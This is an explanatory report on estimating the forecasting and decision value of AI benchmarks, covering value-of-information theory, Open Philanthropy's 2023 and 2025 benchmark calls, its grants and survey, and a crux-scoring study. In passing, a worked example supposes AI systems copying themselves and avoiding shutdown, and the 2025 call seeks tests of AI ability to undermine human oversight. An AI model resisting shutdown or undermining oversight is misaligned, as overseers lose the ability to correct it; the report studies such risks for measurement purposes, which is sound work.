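# Estimating what a proposed AI measurement is worth to forecasts and decisions

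## What a measurement can be worth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An evaluation is any organised test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It may use a benchmark, but it may also consist of specialists probing a single model for a week, or of an experiment on people who do a job with and without the model's help. Benchmarks become less useful as AI systems improve, and a benchmark is saturated when the best systems all score so high that the scores no longer distinguish them.

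Foundations, governments and AI developers pay for these measurements, usually because they believe the results will help someone make better forecasts or decisions. Funders can't easily tell in advance whether a particular proposal will do so. They have to judge whether the results will change what anyone expects or does, and whether publishing them will also help or push developers to build more capable systems.

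A measurement can have forecasting value, decision value and a steering effect, which are separate. Forecasting value is how much the result is expected to change probabilities about a question people care about, whether or not anyone acts on the new probabilities. Decision value is the expected gain from decisions that would differ depending on the result, so it is zero if every possible result leads to the same action. The steering effect is the measurement's influence on what developers build, how fast they build it and how much money goes in, as distinct from what people learn. For example, a benchmark could shift every forecaster's estimate without changing any budget, or forecasters could learn almost nothing from a benchmark that still gives engineers a target to work towards for two years.

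### Information and decisions

The theory behind decision value comes from business statistics. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) considers someone who must choose an action without knowing the true state of the world, and who could pay for an experiment first. For each result the experiment might produce, the decision-maker works out what they would then believe and which action would then be best. They average the expected worth of those best actions, weighting each by the probability of its result, and subtract the expected worth of the action they would take today. The difference is the value of information, which is how much better off they expect to be if they learn the result before acting. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this method preposterior analysis because it considers the beliefs someone would hold after a result (posterior beliefs) before there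 is one.

In an invented example, a funder thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the next generation of AI models will pose some hazard, and could pay for safeguards now. Compared with doing nothing, which counts as 0, acting gains 60 if the hazard is real and loses 20 if it is not. The unit can be anything, as long as it also measures what is given up to run a test. Raiffa and Schlaifer imagined a clinic director who uses the number of patients cured to measure both the benefit of a new drug and what is given up to test it.

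Without a test, acting is worth 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 4. That is better than 0, so the funder acts.

Now suppose the funder could learn the truth first. With probability 0.3 the hazard is real and the funder gains 60; with probability 0.7 it is not, and the funder keeps the money and gets 0. That comes to 18, so perfect information adds 14. In general, with θ for the state of the world, a for the action and u(a, θ) for the worth of taking that action in that state, the expected value of perfect information is

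EVPI = E[ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

where E stands for the average over everything still unknown. On the left the funder learns the state and then picks an action. On the right the funder has to pick first.

Five years later, *Information Value Theory* (1966), by the Stanford engineer Ronald Howard, described the same quantity more vividly. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and asked what one should pay him. That price is an upper bound on what any real experiment about the unknown quantity can be worth. Howard compared the idea to the Carnot engine, the ideal engine against which engineers judge real ones. A funder can use the bound as a quick first filter. In the example, no test is worth more than 14, however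 good it is.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that one is available which is right 80% of the time, whether the hazard is real or not. A positive result then has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and it raises the probability of the hazard to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. A negative result has probability 0.62 and lowers it to 0.06/0.62, about 0.10. After a positive result acting is worth 30.5, and the funder acts. After a negative result acting would lose 12.3 on average, so the funder holds back and gets 0. The average over both results is 0.38 × 30.5 = 11.6, which is 7.6 more than the 4 the funder could have had without the test. Raiffa and Schlaifer called this gain the expected value of sample information. With z for the result of the test,

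EVSI = E over z [ max over a of E[ u(a, θ) given z ] ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

Subtracting the expected cost of the test leaves the net gain. The test is worth buying at a price of 5, but at a price of 8 the funder should skip it and act at once.

All of the 7.6 comes from the negative result. A positive result doesn't change what the funder does, and Raiffa and Schlaifer put the value of such a result, once it is known, at exactly 0. So a funder who buys the test, gets a positive and carries on as planned may well feel that the money was wasted, even though buying the test was sensible. It is hard to judge past benchmarks by what followed from them for the same reason, because nobody can observe what would have followed from a different result.

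### Information and forecasts

The calculation needs a table of payoffs, and people who commission research often have none. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (*Annals of Statistics*, 1979) begins by observing that the textbook way to design an experiment is to choose a utility function and maximise its expected value, but that a scientist cannot normally be expected to know what the results are worth. Many questions about AI raise the same problem, because people want to know when a capability will arrive long before they know what they would do about it.

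Forecasting value gets round this by measuring uncertainty directly. The usual measure is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is largest, at 1 bit, when p is 0.5, and it is 0 when the answer is certain. The forecasting value of a measurement is the entropy before it minus the entropy expected after it:

forecasting value = H(p) − E[ H(posterior) ]

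In the example, the entropy before the test, H(0.3), is 0.88 bits. It is 0.95 bits after a positive result and 0.46 after a negative one, so the average after the test is 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.62 × 0.46 ≈ 0.65 bits. The test therefore provides about 0.24 bits of information, compared with 0.88 for perfect information.

The positive result leaves the funder more uncertain than before, since 0.63 is closer to an even chance than 0.3 is, but the funder has still learned something, because the probability has doubled. Each result can instead be scored by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new belief lies from the old one and is never negative. The positive result then scores 0.34 bits and the negative one 0.17. Their weighted average is again 0.24 bits, so the two methods give the same expected value before the result is known and differ only in how they score each result.

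In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) used this second count to estimate forecasting value from prediction markets, where people bet on real events and the price serves as a shared probability. They asked eight language models to propose cruxes, meaning questions whose answers should change beliefs about a larger question, for 293 markets. Then they compared each market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved with its average price in the 24 hours after. Stronger models did better, with a correlation of 0.90 between scores on this task and independent measures of capability. But even the best model only narrowly beat a baseline of randomly chosen times. Models released since may have improved on that. Still, this is some evidence that it is hard to pick in advance which result will move a forecast, as a funder reading proposals has to do.

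Nobody can recover the value of a single crux from one price movement, because the movement that would have followed the opposite answer never happened. Dai and colleagues could therefore estimate only an average over many cruxes. They also note that different measures can rank the same questions differently. Some measures depend only on how strongly a result would favour one answer over the other, not on how likely the result is. A test that comes out positive one time in a thousand, and settles the question when it does, scores well on such a measure but badly on expected entropy reduction.

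*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could get from it. It shows that for a forecaster scored with a logarithmic penalty, this value equals the mutual information between the signal and the state, which is the same as the expected reduction in entropy. Forecasting value is therefore the decision value for someone whose only decision is which probability to announce. The equality fails for people who face other decisions.

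### When the two come apart

This variation keeps the same hazard and test but lowers the loss from needless action from 20 to 2, perhaps because the safeguards turn out to be cheap.

| | Needless action loses 20 | Needless action loses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of acting without a test | 4 | 16.6 |
| Probability of the hazard above which acting pays | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Perfect information adds | 14 | 1.4 |
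| The 80% test adds | 7.6 | 0 |
| Information in the test | 0.24 bits | 0.24 bits |

The forecasts move as far as before. A negative result still lowers the probability of the hazard from 0.30 to 0.10, which most forecasters would call a large update. But cheap safeguards are still worth buying at 0.10 (acting is worth 4.0 on average), so the funder acts after either result and the measurement's decision value is zero.

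A measurement has decision value only if its possible results would put the estimated probability on different sides of the point at which the action becomes worthwhile. If safeguards are cheap, a test would have to be right about 93% of the time before a negative result could justify the funder in forgoing them. If they are expensive, the threshold is about 56%, and a test below it provides a little information but has no decision value. Before doing the harder arithmetic on any proposal, it therefore helps to ask which result would make a named person act differently and how likely that result is. If nobody can describe such a result, the case for the measurement has to rest on its forecasting value or its steering effect.

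Howard made the general complaint in 1966 that Claude Shannon's theory of information, the source of the entropy formula, depends only on probabilities. If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, the news of either carries the same information. His example was a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost exactly would add 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

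The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as that of the company's own cost, a difference of one bit of entropy, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much. This is because a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether it wins the contract, whereas one that knows its own cost can only avoid bidding too low. Howard also found that knowing both quantities adds 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values, even though the quantities are independent. So a funder can't work out the value of a set of measurements by valuing each one separately and adding the results.

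More often the sum is too high, because measurements overlap. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a signal relative to the information already reflected in a person's decisions. If those decisions already reflect equivalent information, the new signal adds little, however informative it is alone. In the hazard example with expensive safeguards, suppose that the funder already has the 80% test and can buy another that is just as accurate and has independent errors. The new test still provides about 0.16 bits, but its decision value is only 0.64, against 7.6 for the first, because it changes the action only when it is positive and the first was negative. A proposal for a fifth benchmark of some ability should therefore be valued by what it adds to the other four.

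Information cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse, since he can always ignore a result and do what he would have done anyway. Amin and colleagues show how this guarantee fails for ordinary people. In their example, a person receives advice from an AI system and treats it as independent of what he already knows, although both rest partly on the same evidence. He counts the shared evidence twice and can end up deciding worse than he would have with no advice.

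The same thing can happen with test results. The funder with cheap safeguards might read one negative result in a developer's report and again in somebody else's summary, and count it as two separate tests. Two independent negatives would lower the probability of the hazard to 0.026, below the 0.03 at which it becomes worth acting, so the funder cancels the safeguards. The correct probability is 0.10, so the safeguards were worth having. Averaged over both possible results, this funder is about 2.5 worse off than if the test had never existed. The mistake is easy to make because AI results pass through many summaries and different benchmarks often draw on similar tasks.

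### Why AI measurement is harder

In the textbook case, one decision-maker chooses the experiment and receives the payoffs. A published AI result reaches developers, officials, investors and rival laboratories, who want different things. The proof that information cannot hurt assumes that the person using it has the same aims as the person valuing it. An investor who pays for a larger training run because of a high score may well be better off, but a funder who wanted more time for safety work would consider that decision a loss. Estimating decision value therefore means working out how particular users would respond and judging their decisions by the funder's aims. The total can be negative even if every user behaves sensibly.

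Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas for the value of information also assume that the total value of running an experiment and acting on the result splits into the cost of the experiment and the payoff of the final action, and that the probability of each state does not depend on which experiment one runs. The second assumption is reasonable for one of their stock examples, a buyer deciding whether to accept a batch of parts, because inspecting a sample does not change how many of the rest are defective. It is much less reasonable for a benchmark, because it leaves out the steering effect. Developers can train against a benchmark, advertise with it and use it to choose what to fix next.

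The size of this steering effect can matter a great deal. The payoffs in the hazard example only compare acting with not acting, so they leave out the damage that the hazard does either way. That damage matters once the measurement can change the hazard's probability. Suppose the hazard does 500 of damage, of which acting averts 60. The 80% test, which has a decision value of 7.6, then does more harm than good if publishing it raises the probability of the hazard from 0.30 to above about 0.317. A fall of the same size would double the test's value. These figures are made up and don't indicate how large real steering effects are. But when the harm at stake is much larger than the part that any one decision can avert, a small change in its probability, in either direction, can outweigh everything that people learn from the measurement, and an estimate that omits this effect could have the wrong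 sign.

*Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), lecture notes from a summer school run by the learned society SIPTA, gives the usual theorem that if a decision-maker can delay a decision without loss to observe a result that might change it, waiting is strictly better than deciding now. In AI, waiting usually involves some loss, because developers release models on their own schedules, and laws and budgets get settled whether or not the benchmark is ready.

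Saturation also shortens the period by ending it sooner. Once every new system scores close to full marks, the score is equally likely whether or not the system poses the hazard. The posterior then equals the prior, so forecasting value and decision value both drop to zero. If there is an even chance that the 80% test will be late or saturated by the time the funder has to choose, its value falls from 7.6 to 3.8, and it is no longer worth buying at a price of 5.

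## A funder's 2023 call for agent benchmarks, and its survey on whether they would speed up AI

In November 2023 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered to fund AI measurements that it hoped would change experts' minds. Two months earlier it had asked people who work on AI risk whether such measurements would do more harm than good. Its case was qualitative, but it stated what information it wanted and why it thought the side effects were worth accepting.

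Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw the funder's grants for research on AI risk, announced two calls for proposals in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023). The first was for benchmarks of agents built from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Such an agent is an LLM connected to a program that carries out the actions the LLM chooses, such as running code or clicking on a web page, and returns the results to the LLM. The second call was for any other research that might show how LLMs would affect the world within a few years.

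### What would persuade a sceptic

Open Philanthropy's call started from a disagreement among experts. Some expected LLM agents to outdo human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought that hype and narrow benchmarks had made the systems look far more capable than they were. Standard tests could not settle the disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants who worried about AI catastrophe and those who did not broadly agreed on how fast scores on such tests would rise, so learning the scores would do little to show which group was right.

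The funder wanted benchmarks from which people could extrapolate whether and when agents would replace humans in major professions, cause destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up technological research, especially research on AI itself. It wanted a high score to make a sceptical expert much more open to the idea that these things would happen soon, and a low score to make a worried expert less worried for the time being.

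A benchmark would have to be very accurate to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gives a probability of 0.05 to the claim that agents will soon automate large parts of major professions, and a worried colleague gives it 0.60. A benchmark that is right 80% of the time then gives a positive result. The sceptic moves to 0.17 and the colleague to 0.86, so they are further apart than before. The benchmark would have to be right 95% of the time to bring the sceptic to 0.50.

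Even that assumes that both agree on how likely each score would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The funder's highest priority, construct validity, addresses this assumption. The term comes from psychological testing and means how closely a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks from real professions and set a higher bar for games, because it expected sceptics and enthusiasts to draw very different conclusions from the same performance at a game.

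The funder also wanted the hardest tasks to be consequential. An agent that can look up simple facts on the web might be close to doing a job or nowhere near it, so full marks on such tasks would not reduce the disagreement. At least one task should therefore take a typical expert in a common and well-paid profession a few hours or more. The most extreme example came from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who had proposed telling an AI system to make a million dollars.

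The funder's remaining priority was a continuous scale. If a benchmark has only very hard tasks and grades them pass or fail, systems score zero for years and then improve suddenly, without warning. Partial credit and easier tasks of increasing difficulty would help, but Open Philanthropy said it did not know how to guarantee smooth progress. Scores on several earlier benchmarks had jumped from under 10% to over 50%.

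In exchange, the funder was willing to accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs or had only ten or twenty tasks. Having so few tasks makes scores less precise. With twenty tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with under 2 for the 812 tasks of WebArena, an existing test of web use. The trade is probably right for the funder's purpose, since a precise score on tasks that nobody finds convincing would not change the sceptic's view at all.

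Open Philanthropy's case was weakest on how the benchmarks would affect decisions. It hoped that policymakers would draw on a new scientific consensus to set safety and security requirements, but it did not name an official or a company that would act differently at a particular score. Its argument was therefore mainly that the benchmarks would improve forecasts, and it expected decisions to follow.

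The second call could have helped people turn benchmark scores into beliefs about AI's real-world impact. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for studies of that impact listed randomised trials of whether LLMs make workers more productive, opinion polls, interviews with people who deploy agents, collections of case studies and surveys of experts. The funder was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which an expert states what would happen in the world if a benchmark score reached a given level. But this call closed in May 2024 after only $2 million in grants, compared with $25 million for the benchmark call. Part of the $2 million funded a panel of experts who would forecast AI capabilities and their economic effects.

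### The survey

Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer. Better measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or let researchers improve architectures and training methods faster. She considered acceleration harmful, other things being equal, because the world was not ready for very powerful systems. But she thought two benefits outweighed this harm. The measurements could convince people that such systems were coming soon, if that was true, and could make it possible to require precautions once a system reached a given level of ability.

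She also worried about the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each launch a project on their own, a harmful project goes ahead as soon as one of them wrongly thinks it is good. If ten funders each had an independent 10% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 65%. A funder about to act should therefore ask whether others with the same information have held back for good reason.

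So she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that it destroys humanity or its future. She enclosed one page on the risks and benefits and four on the projects she expected to fund, and asked whether the work would be positive or negative, ignoring whatever else the time and money could do. Thirty people replied:

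| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first instincts were less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once, 11 felt torn, and the other three either had no instinct or disliked it. Twenty-five rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Cotra wanted to know whether most informed people who shared her concerns would want to stop her. Most would not. Even if all 17 people who did not answer had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour and 18 against.

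The survey did not measure how large either effect would be. Someone who thought the benefits barely exceeded the harm would give the same answer as someone who thought the benefits were ten times as large as the harm. The 14 who leaned positive were, by that option's definition, less confident than they usually were about AI strategy questions. The question also set aside other uses of the money, so the answers could not show that the grants were a good use of it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who answered "positive", thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra could be doing something better with her time.

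Cotra chose the people herself. She tried to include academics, staff of AI companies, policy specialists and pessimists, but everyone on the list already worked on AI risk. The 17 who let her publish their names included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, whose organisation had incubated the evaluation group METR and who, as Open Philanthropy disclosed, is married to Cotra. A poll like this can reveal an error that one funder has made alone, but not one that the whole field shares, and people who have read the same arguments for years may well share some errors.

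### The case against, and the replies

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI, answered "no idea". He accepted that people probably need to see what AI systems can do, but thought there was no workable plan for what to do once dangerous capabilities arrived. He expected developers to train their systems until the warning signs disappeared, carry on regardless, or realise they were in deep trouble and switch to a different technology. He wanted people to start work immediately on hard limits and alternative technologies. He also feared that evaluations would miss the real problems and make people feel safer than they were.

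Soares already knew which action he favoured, and no likely score would have changed that, so the decision value for him was close to zero. It could be higher for a minister or a company board that gives the danger a probability of 5%, because they may need evidence before agreeing to any limit. Cotra's hope of convincing people of short timelines depended on audiences like these. But Soares's objection applies to them too if they would see the evidence and still do nothing.

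Precautions tied to measured capability are an attempt to deal with this. A developer or government commits in advance to an action, such as better security or a pause in training, if a system crosses a stated threshold. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025), the text of a later call, points out that people with very different forecasts can accept such a rule, because those who think the threshold is far off do not expect to have to act on it soon. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If developers keep such promises, a test result changes what they do and the measurement has decision value. Soares could imagine evaluations helping to set and enforce limits on capability, but did not expect people to use them that way. The dispute is therefore about whether developers and governments will keep their commitments under pressure,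 which a survey in 2023 could not have shown.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, leaned positive but thought the harm depended on how much research on frontier agents the money would fund or encourage. He thought a $5 million run that trained a leading model on a wide variety of games would be bad, but that smaller fine-tuning runs, under about $1 million, were probably fine.

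The rules of the benchmark call partly addressed his concern. Open Philanthropy excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it required every project to report results for at least one baseline agent and accepted that some grantees would improve agents along the way. Max Nadeau, who worked on the calls, told applicants in a webinar that he expected most of the effort to go into measurement. The slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs* (2023), suggest that researchers could sometimes limit the risk by not releasing a benchmark. Withholding a benchmark would weaken the steering effect, but it would also make the tasks harder for sceptics to inspect, and the funder needed sceptics to believe the scores.

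Jonathan Uesato, another respondent, was more confident about tests of dangerous capabilities than about tests of general usefulness. He thought the results of dangerous-capability tests were easier to interpret, and that the tests were less directly aligned with making AI more capable overall. By this reasoning, a benchmark of cyberattacks is safer to fund than a benchmark of office work, though a developer who wants to sell security tools might use the cyberattack benchmark to improve its models.

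### Where the money went

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from the foundation Good Ventures, which publishes a short page on many of the grants, such as *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* (2024). The 16 grants below account for $18.6 million of the $25 million.

| Recipient | Amount | Subject of the benchmark | Grant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | Biology research | Good Ventures |
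| Stanford University | $2,937,000 | Cyberattacks | Good Ventures |
| New York University | $2,077,350 | Cyber operations | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland | $1,721,079 | Cybersecurity | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | Evaluating, replicating and doing research | Good Ventures |
| Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | Speeding up AI research | Good Ventures |
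| Princeton University (Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
| Princeton University (Narayanan) | $863,143 | AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of Illinois | $800,000 | Hacking | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University | $756,396 | Academic machine-learning research | Open Philanthropy |
| University of California, Berkeley | $739,866 | Software engineering | Good Ventures |
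| Carnegie Mellon University | $547,452 | Web-based office work | Open Philanthropy |
| Cambridge in America | $517,693 | Data science | Good Ventures |
| Straumli | $400,000 | Cyberattacks | Open Philanthropy |
| Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | Speeding up AI research | Open Philanthropy |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | Forecasting | Open Philanthropy |

About $7.9 million of this went to five projects on hacking and cybersecurity, and about $3.1 million to four on AI or machine-learning research. Much less went to projects on ordinary professional work, although the replacement of human workers was first in the call's list of things to foresee.

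The Carnegie Mellon grant has a clear product. With support from Open Philanthropy, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with its own websites, files and chat system, in which language models play the colleagues. Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours on its 175 tasks, which range from coding to finance and personnel work. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and an agent's score on a task is

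score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (1 if it passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

The best model in the updated version of the paper, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit. The formula implies that it earned about 48% of the points on an average task. At roughly $4.20 a task, a full run costs about $735, so other groups can afford to repeat it. Newer models probably score much higher.

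Partial credit gives the funder the continuous scale it wanted, but the benchmark's construct validity is less certain. Xu and colleagues consulted a US government database of jobs when choosing which kinds of work to cover, but devised most of the tasks from their own knowledge of such workplaces, and they acknowledged that the tasks may differ from what people in real companies do. They also wrote that the tasks were on the simpler side, because programs had to grade them, and that they could not afford to test human professionals for comparison. They warned readers not to conclude from the benchmark alone that any job was about to disappear. A sceptic could therefore accept a high score and still doubt that agents were about to take over a profession, the doubt that Open Philanthropy had hoped to resolve.

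Other researchers have used the benchmark. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) extends it to test agents with a large set of tools, and says it was chosen because it was closer to real applications than the alternatives. Forecasts or policies that changed because of TheAgentCompany are harder to find.

The Princeton grant went to a group led by Karthik Narasimhan, who had already helped create SWE-bench, a prominent test of whether models can fix real software problems. *CodeClash* (2025), a newer coding benchmark, cites works from his group including two from 2024: SWE-bench Multimodal, an extension of SWE-bench, and SWE-agent, a system that gives models an interface for doing software engineering automatically. It is unclear whether the grant paid for either. The counterfactual share may be low, since a group that had built one well-known benchmark might have built the next without this funder.

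*ML Research Benchmark* (2024) appeared two months after the award to the Algorithmic Research Group and covers the same subject, though its connection with the grant is also uncertain. Agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced baseline results for many research tasks but did no non-trivial research. A low score like this should have reassured a worried expert in 2024. But the paper also describes the shortfall as "an important area for future development", because agents that could do such research might greatly speed up progress in AI. Open Philanthropy had wanted to know about the same ability in order to warn people.

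The best evidence that the benchmarks were used comes from biology and cybersecurity. FutureHouse published LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, and a Stanford team published Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. According to Coefficient Giving, the British and American governments' AI safety institutes used both when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Officials with a reason to care about the results therefore saw them within about a year of the grants. The funder did not claim that the institutes or the companies would have acted differently without the benchmarks.

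Models also improved quickly on LAB-Bench. The funder noted in early 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five categories it cited, less than a year into a two-year grant. FutureHouse had kept 20% of the questions private to detect models that had trained on the rest, but this can't keep the benchmark from becoming outdated as models get better at the tasks.

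### Paying people who also build agents

Critics of the programme noticed that at least two grants had gone to professors who were building agents themselves. Narasimhan had described his goal as building intelligent agents and was particularly interested in autonomous ones. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, had co-founded All Hands AI, which makes an open-source software agent now called OpenHands. FutureHouse also counts as an agent builder, since Good Ventures describes FutureHouse's mission as building semi-autonomous AIs that can conduct scientific research.

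The requirement for baseline results made such recipients likely, because people who can test an agent properly usually know how to build one. Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenHands. On the one model they tested with both OpenHands and a rival framework, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks and the rival completed 4.0%. A weaker agent would have understated the model's ability, so the funder got better information by paying experts. Those experts also got a detailed list of what their agents could not do.

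One reply to the critics was that a funder can check whether it has received a benchmark, which it can't do for the results of many research grants, and that money for measurement might draw researchers away from building agents. Another was that developers would have found other targets without the benchmarks, whereas the information would have been new. If so, the funding would account for a smaller share of the benchmarks' steering effect than of their forecasting value. This is plausible for software engineering, where SWE-bench already existed, but less convincing for office work, where good targets were scarcer.

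Xu and colleagues found that their agents did better at software tasks than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. They suspect that developers had concentrated on coding, partly because prominent benchmarks measured it and partly because so much code is available for training. They did not test this explanation, but if they are right, a popular benchmark of office work could lead developers to work more on office tasks.

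Test environments can also be used to train agents. Good Ventures describes the Berkeley grant as support for a benchmark built with the group's Repository2Environment framework. In 2025 members of that group published R2E-Gym, a set of environments for improving freely available coding agents, which *SWE-Next* (2026) cites in its work on producing software tasks for agents. Even if none of the grant money went into R2E-Gym, it shows how easily work on measuring agents can lead to training them. Cotra seems right to worry that benchmarks could speed up AI, but this evidence doesn't show how much the grants have done so, or whether the benefits are larger, as she judges.

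### The 2025 call

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy issued another call, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, with larger grants of $200,000 to $5 million and applications open until April 1. This time it wanted benchmarks tied to global catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, automated AI research and the ability to undermine human oversight. It asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days, whereas in 2023 it had asked for tasks that would take a typical expert a few hours. It also invited research on how to run and interpret evaluations, and on how outsiders could test companies' models without weakening security.

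The most important change was that Coefficient Giving wanted tests that could rule risks in as well as out. A fairly easy test can only rule them out. Suppose a model has a 0.3 probability of being dangerous, every dangerous model passes the test, and half of the harmless ones pass too. A model that fails is safe, but a pass raises the probability of danger only to 0.46. A government that will act only above 0.5 does nothing in either case, so the test has no decision value for it. Now suppose that only dangerous models can pass a much harder test, and that half of them do. A pass shows that the model is dangerous, and the government acts. A fail still leaves a 0.18 probability of danger, so it is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

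The call also shows more concern about steering. The funder preferred tests of specific dangerous abilities to tests of general skills, wanted private test sets, and invited guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into targets for developers. But it also listed as a priority the ability to do AI research, which most directly speeds up AI.

In the comments on the announcement, one reader revived old disputes by arguing that nobody could draw a decision-relevant conclusion from tests like Cybench, and that companies' safety policies were for show. The funder's representative replied that companies were not the main audience, and that such tests gave some evidence about catastrophic risk and were already informing safety policies and governance proposals. The representative also conceded that nobody could work out exactly what to do from the results alone, and that the tests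 needed to become harder and more robust before people could rely on them. These claims are more modest than the 2023 hope that benchmarks would bring opposing experts together.

A similar exchange followed *Evals projects I'd like to see* (2025), a post by a member of the funder's staff who had received many proposals for new benchmarks and asked for more on outside access and the science of evaluation. One suggestion was to measure how much a finished model gains from later improvements such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. A commenter worried that this would show developers where to invest and proposed studying an old model instead. The staff member welcomed that idea but doubted that work outside the leading companies would speed them up much, and thought it might make sense to keep the methods private.

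Another call, on using AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, closed in February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of the proposals than it had planned, according to its *Request for Proposals*.

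## Asking forecasters which results would change their minds

Before Open Philanthropy called for benchmarks that would change sceptics' minds, it had funded a study of what would change them. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about the danger from AI. Their paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, scored possible future events by how much each would change the participants' beliefs. The researchers knew of no earlier project that had applied such scores to AI questions. The scores depend only on people's current beliefs, so a funder can calculate them for a measurement before anyone makes it.

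### From three answers to a score

The method starts from an ultimate question, U, which is what people really want to know, and a candidate crux, C, which will have an answer sooner. A forecaster gives three probabilities: that the ultimate outcome happens, that the crux happens, and that the ultimate outcome happens if the crux does. These determine a fourth, because a consistent forecaster's present belief is the average of the beliefs they might hold later:

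P(U given not C) = [ P(U) − P(C) × P(U given C) ] ÷ [ 1 − P(C) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence then measures how far each answer would move the forecaster. For a move from probability p to probability r it is

KL = r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

The score of the crux is the average of the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each answer.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented forecaster, Alice. She thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 35% chance that AI systems will show by 2030 that they can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. If they do, she would raise her forecast to 28%. If they do not, her forecast has to fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%. The rise scores 0.026 bits and the fall 0.009 bits, which average 0.015 bits when weighted by the probability of each outcome.

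An oracle that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all the entropy in her forecast, which is 0.72 bits. The crux is therefore worth 2.1% as much as the oracle (0.015 ÷ 0.72). Rosenberg and colleagues call this figure the percentage of the maximum. The best questions in their study also scored only about 2%.

The percentage lets us compare people who start from very different forecasts. Suppose a sceptic puts the catastrophe at 0.1%, gives some crux a 1% chance, and would move to 1% if the crux happened. The sceptic can expect only about 0.0002 bits from the crux, roughly a seventieth of what Alice gets from hers, but this is 1.8% of the sceptic's maximum. However, the percentage doesn't show how little the sceptic's forecast is likely to move in absolute terms, which is usually what matters for a decision. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10%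 chance of ever reaching 1%.

Questions about improbable events score low, however dramatic the events are. Two separate incidents in which AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people would raise the median sceptic's forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the question ranked low because the sceptics gave this a probability of about 0.2%.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the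 median concerned participant for 31. The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls.

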